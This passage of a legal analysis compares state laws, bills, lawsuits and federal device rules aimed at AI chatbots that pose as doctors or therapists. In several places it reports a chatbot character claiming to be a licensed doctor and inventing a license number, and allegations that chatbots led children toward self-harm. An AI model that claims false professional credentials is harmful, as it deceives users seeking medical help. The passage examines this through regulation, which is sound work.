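A product can also use a doctor's title while denying that it is a doctor. Athni's *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals* describes Doctronic, which markets itself as an AI doctor but states that it is unlicensed and does not practice medicine. In January 2026, Utah partnered with the company to automate routine prescription refills. Despite the disclaimers, the state's medical licensing board objected to what the software did. It said that a refill requires a professional to check for side effects and for reasons to stop the drug, and it recommended suspending the program.

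### Laws on titles and false credentials

The table compares Pennsylvania's Act with six newer measures. New York's is still a bill.

| Measure | Who is liable | What it forbids | Does a disclaimer help? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act (1985) | Any "person", probably including a company | Practicing medicine, or claiming authority to practice it, without a license | No rule | The Board, through the courts; prosecutors |
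| Delaware H.B. 191 (approved April 2026) | A "nonhuman entity", with no definition | Using medical and nursing titles | No rule | The bill names nobody |
| California AB 489 (in force January 2026) | Whoever develops or deploys the AI | Terms that imply a health care license or a licensed human provider | No rule, but it could matter to the second ban | Health care licensing boards |
| New York S7263A (not enacted) | The chatbot's operator | Knowingly permitting a chatbot to impersonate a licensed professional | Not if it only reveals that the chatbot isn't human | Attorney general |
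| Illinois Public Act 104-0054 (in force August 2025) | Any individual, corporation or entity | Offering therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | Probably not | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation |
| Nevada AB 406 (in force July 2025) | The AI's provider | Implying that AI is a therapist, psychiatrist or doctor; offering AI programmed to provide mental health care | Possibly, on what the provider implied | Division of Public and Behavioral Health |
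| Tennessee SB 1580 (in force July 2026) | Whoever makes the claim | Representing AI as a qualified mental health professional | Possibly, on what the claim meant | The state and private plaintiffs, under consumer protection law |

The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 191* (2026) bars a "nonhuman entity", which includes an AI agent, from getting a nurse's or physician assistant's license or a doctor's certificate, and from using titles such as "Doctor", "Dr.", "Physician" and "Nurse". The text contains no separate ban on practicing medicine, although Cooley writes that the law bars such an entity from doing so. The bill's sponsor, Representative Cindy Romer, said it "does not ban AI in healthcare", according to the Cape Gazette's *Healthcare AI bill passes unanimously in the House* (2026).

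Emilie would seem to break the Delaware rule by calling herself a doctor, but it is unclear who would be held responsible. If the "nonhuman entity" is the chatbot, Delaware has nobody to punish, a problem Pennsylvania avoids by regulating a "person". The phrase might include the company, since a corporation isn't human either, but read that literally, the ban on "Dr." would also cause problems for brands such as Dr Pepper. The bill specifies no penalty, although the chapters it amends may supply one. It also covers only titles, so a chatbot that wrote "I am licensed in Delaware" without calling itself a doctor might not break it.

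California's law fits the Emilie case much better. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) made the state's existing bans on falsely implying a health care license enforceable against anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system that uses the forbidden terms "in the advertising or functionality". "Functionality" presumably includes what a chatbot writes. A California board would therefore only have to show that the company built or ran such a system. It would not have to prove that the company was the speaker, or choose between arguing that the company "allowed" the claim and arguing that it made the claim through its software.

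The bill also forbids terms implying that a licensed "natural person" is providing the advice or assessment. Character.AI's notice that its characters are not real people could help the company under this ban, but it would help less under the older bans, which concern whether anyone has a license. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, so one conversation like Emilie's could contain several. The licensing boards can ask a court for an injunction, much as Pennsylvania's Board has done. According to the California Board of Psychology's *Health Advice from Artificial Intelligence*, the law took effect on January 1, 2026.

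The California law is weak evidence that Pennsylvania's Act doesn't cover chatbots, though Character Technologies might cite it in its defense. While the bill was pending, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489* (2025) stated that existing law explicitly covered "only" the misrepresentation of "individuals or corporations" as medical providers. The company could argue that if California needed a new law for chatbots, Pennsylvania does too. But legislatures often pass a law to remove a doubt, and a California committee in 2025 had no special knowledge of what Pennsylvania's legislators meant in 1985.

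### New York's bill on impersonation

New York's bill would address the issues in the Emilie case most directly. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), an operator could not "knowingly permit" a chatbot to impersonate "an actual or fictitious practitioner" in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. Because the bill asks only whether a human's conduct would be a crime, no one would have to decide whether software can practice medicine. The word "fictitious" covers an invented doctor like Emilie. The bill applies to law, health care and other licensed professions.

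Under the bill, operators could not escape liability by notifying users that they are talking to "a non-human chatbot system". This would defeat part of Character Technologies' defense, but perhaps not all of it, because the company's notices also tell users to treat everything as fiction, and the bill does not mention that kind of notice. A court might treat both kinds alike, but the company could argue that the legislature had ruled out only the first.

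In other respects the bill would be harder to enforce than Pennsylvania's Act. The attorney general would have to prove that the operator knowingly permitted the impersonation. The bill presumes only that an operator knows a chatbot cannot lawfully practice a profession, not that it knows a particular character claims to. An operator is also not liable when the impersonation results from a user "intentionally circumventing" its terms of service or safeguards. Character Technologies could point to its rule against medical advice and blame whoever wrote Emilie's profile, but the attorney general would answer that the profile didn't make the model invent a license number.

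Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* objected that an earlier version of the bill covered any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlicensed practice if a human gave it, even without a false credential. That rule would have covered the harmful advice that Pennsylvania's Act may miss, but also a great deal of useful information. The amended bill drops it and, as Dechert notes, no longer lets users sue. The attorney general could seek an injunction and up to $15,000 for each day of violation.

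New York has not enacted the bill. Dechert reports that the Senate passed it on May 26, 2026, but the history in LegiScan's *Imposes liability for damages caused by a chatbot impersonating certain licensed professionals* (2025) shows only an amendment that day. The Senate sent the bill to its Rules Committee on June 5, and LegiScan's record in early September showed no later action. The legislative session ends at the end of the year, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

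Governor Kathy Hochul did sign a different chatbot law in October. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the law prohibits certain "unsafe AI companion features" when the user is under 18. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The investigator in the Emilie case was an adult, so a law like this would not have covered his conversation.

### Bans on AI therapy

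Seven states had restricted AI therapy chatbots by November 10, 2026, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). Illinois and Nevada acted in 2025, and Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont followed in 2026. These laws rely largely on states' power to license mental health professionals, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026), so they extend licensing law more than they provide an alternative to it.

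Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* forbids any "individual, corporation, or entity" to provide, advertise or offer therapy, including through "Internet-based artificial intelligence", unless a licensed professional conducts it (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). The Act aims to protect the public from unqualified providers, including "unregulated artificial intelligence systems" (Illinois General Assembly). Pennsylvania's Act has no comparable statement, so the Board has to argue that a general ban covers AI.

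*State Laws on AI Therapy and Mental-Health Chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a comparison published by an app maker, lists penalties of up to $10,000 per violation in Illinois and $15,000 in Nevada. Nevada's law would suit the Emilie case well because it forbids an AI provider to state or imply that its system is a "psychiatrist" or "a doctor". It also forbids offering a system "specifically programmed" for work that would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. A therapy app might meet that description, but a role-playing site could argue that it is programmed for general conversation.

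Vermont allows AI mental health services when a professional provides them or when they are part of an approved study, according to DHInsights. Maine treats offering AI therapy without a licensed professional as an unfair trade practice. Rhode Island's law closely follows the Illinois one. Moen gives the Rhode Island law's effective date as June 22, 2026, but DHInsights gives January 2027.

The count of seven is somewhat high because Tennessee's law only bars companies from promoting or describing an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, or as "able to act as" one. An app like Sol could operate there as long as nobody described it that way. Avoiding the word "therapy" would help Sol less in Illinois, which bans the service as well as the advertising. A regulator there would still have to show that a nightly talk about a user's mood was therapy, the same difficulty discussed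 in the Petrie-Flom Center essay.

These laws may also leave out the products people use most. The Star's *US regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* (2025) reported that many of the laws then in force did not cover general chatbots like ChatGPT, which their makers do not explicitly market for therapy.

Utah allows mental health chatbots but regulates them. Moen reports that a chatbot must disclose that it is AI before first use, when a user returns after seven days away, and whenever a user asks. The state also restricts what companies do with users' data. Cooley reports that Utah has agreed to give ElizaChat, a mental health app, some regulatory flexibility if it operates on agreed terms. Such an agreement does more for a company with an honest product than Pennsylvania's Act, under which no AI company can get permission to practice, but it depends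 on companies being willing to cooperate.

### Kentucky's suit and later state actions

Kentucky's attorney general sued the same company under a different kind of law in *Commonwealth of Kentucky ex rel. Coleman v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, filed in Franklin Circuit Court on January 8, 2026, almost four months before the Board's petition. The Petrie-Flom Center essay lists claims under consumer protection and data privacy law and for unjust enrichment (keeping money gained unfairly). According to Cooley, Kentucky alleges that the company preys on children and leads them to self-harm.

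Consumer protection law could fill some of the gaps in the Medical Practice Act. Under its consumer protection law, Kentucky doesn't have to prove that anybody practiced medicine or claimed a license. If a character encouraged a child to self-harm, it wouldn't matter whether the character was presented as a psychiatrist. Kentucky could also challenge how the company designed and promoted the whole service, whereas the Board's case depends on what a few messages meant.

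Kentucky probably has more to prove than the Board. It has to show that the company's practices were deceptive or otherwise unlawful, so what the company told its users, including in its disclaimers, is likely to be central evidence. The Board can argue that its Act applies even if no one was misled. The company's bankruptcy may also affect Kentucky more, because its unjust enrichment claim seeks money.

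Other states have so far followed Kentucky's approach. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. As of early December, there was no known second suit in which a state accused an AI company of practicing medicine without a license, though a little-publicized one could have gone unnoticed.

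In May 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards nationally, announced a group to draft model guidelines on regulating AI tools in medical practice, according to Cooley. The guidelines could encourage other boards to sue or give them a reason to wait.

### Federal device law

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could regulate some chatbots as medical devices. Cooley explains that federal law treats a product as a device if its maker intends it for use in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or to affect the body's structure or function, unless it works mainly through chemical action, as a drug does. Software can qualify. A chatbot would not need to claim to be a doctor, so device law could cover products that Pennsylvania's Act may miss.

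Whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended use, and the FDA does not have to accept the company's description of that use. The agency can look at the product's design, advertising and website, and at how people actually use it, so a disclaimer does not settle the question. Cooley cites a 1992 case about surgeons' gloves in which a federal court held that a manufacturer cannot avoid device law merely by saying it did not intend to sell a device.

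Character Technologies could reasonably argue that its product is for entertainment. The FDA could point to characters that offer diagnoses, but users wrote most of the profiles, and it is unclear how much a user's description shows about the company's intent. Sol would raise a different problem, because Congress exempted software intended only for general wellness.

According to Cooley, the FDA has mostly left enforcement against chatbots to the states because of timing and limited resources, not a lack of authority. The Petrie-Flom Center essay notes that the agency has shown interest in a "licensure-inspired" premarket review of medical devices that use generative AI. Pennsylvania's Act offers AI companies no license, but such a review might offer them something like one. Passing the review would not by itself make a company a licensed doctor in Pennsylvania.

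### Federal pressure on state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. Cooley points out that the order does not override any state law. It directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones, and it asks for a proposal that Congress could pass to override conflicting state laws. Athni calls the resulting Justice Department group the AI Litigation Task Force.

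Companies have to obey these state laws unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. Levy wrote in late October 2026 that Congress was doing little to regulate AI, though Trump had warned states not to do so. A House bill, the CHATBOT Act (H.R. 7985), would prohibit AI systems from impersonating licensed professionals. If Congress passed it, the federal government would share Pennsylvania's aim, but states might lose some of their power to enforce such a ban.

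A federal law that overrode state "AI laws" might leave general licensing rules like the Medical Practice Act alone, depending on its wording. The Act is probably less likely to be overridden than the newer laws because it applies to everyone and predates chatbots by decades, while Delaware's and California's measures mention AI by name. A company could still argue that Pennsylvania was using an old law to regulate AI, and a broadly worded federal law might support that argument.

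### Pennsylvania's own bill

Pluribus News' *Lawmakers advance new limits on mental health chatbots* (2025) lists Pennsylvania among the states where legislators had introduced bills to ban or restrict mental health chatbots.

The bill does not seem to have become law. Pennsylvania is not on Ruder's November 2026 list of seven states, Moen's October list of laws on AI therapy, or Tobey and colleagues' September count of 12 states with companion chatbot laws. It is unclear how far the bill got. Pennsylvania's two-year legislative session ended on November 30, 2026, and unfinished bills do not carry over, so unless the bill passed in the session's last weeks, a legislator would have to reintroduce it in 2027.
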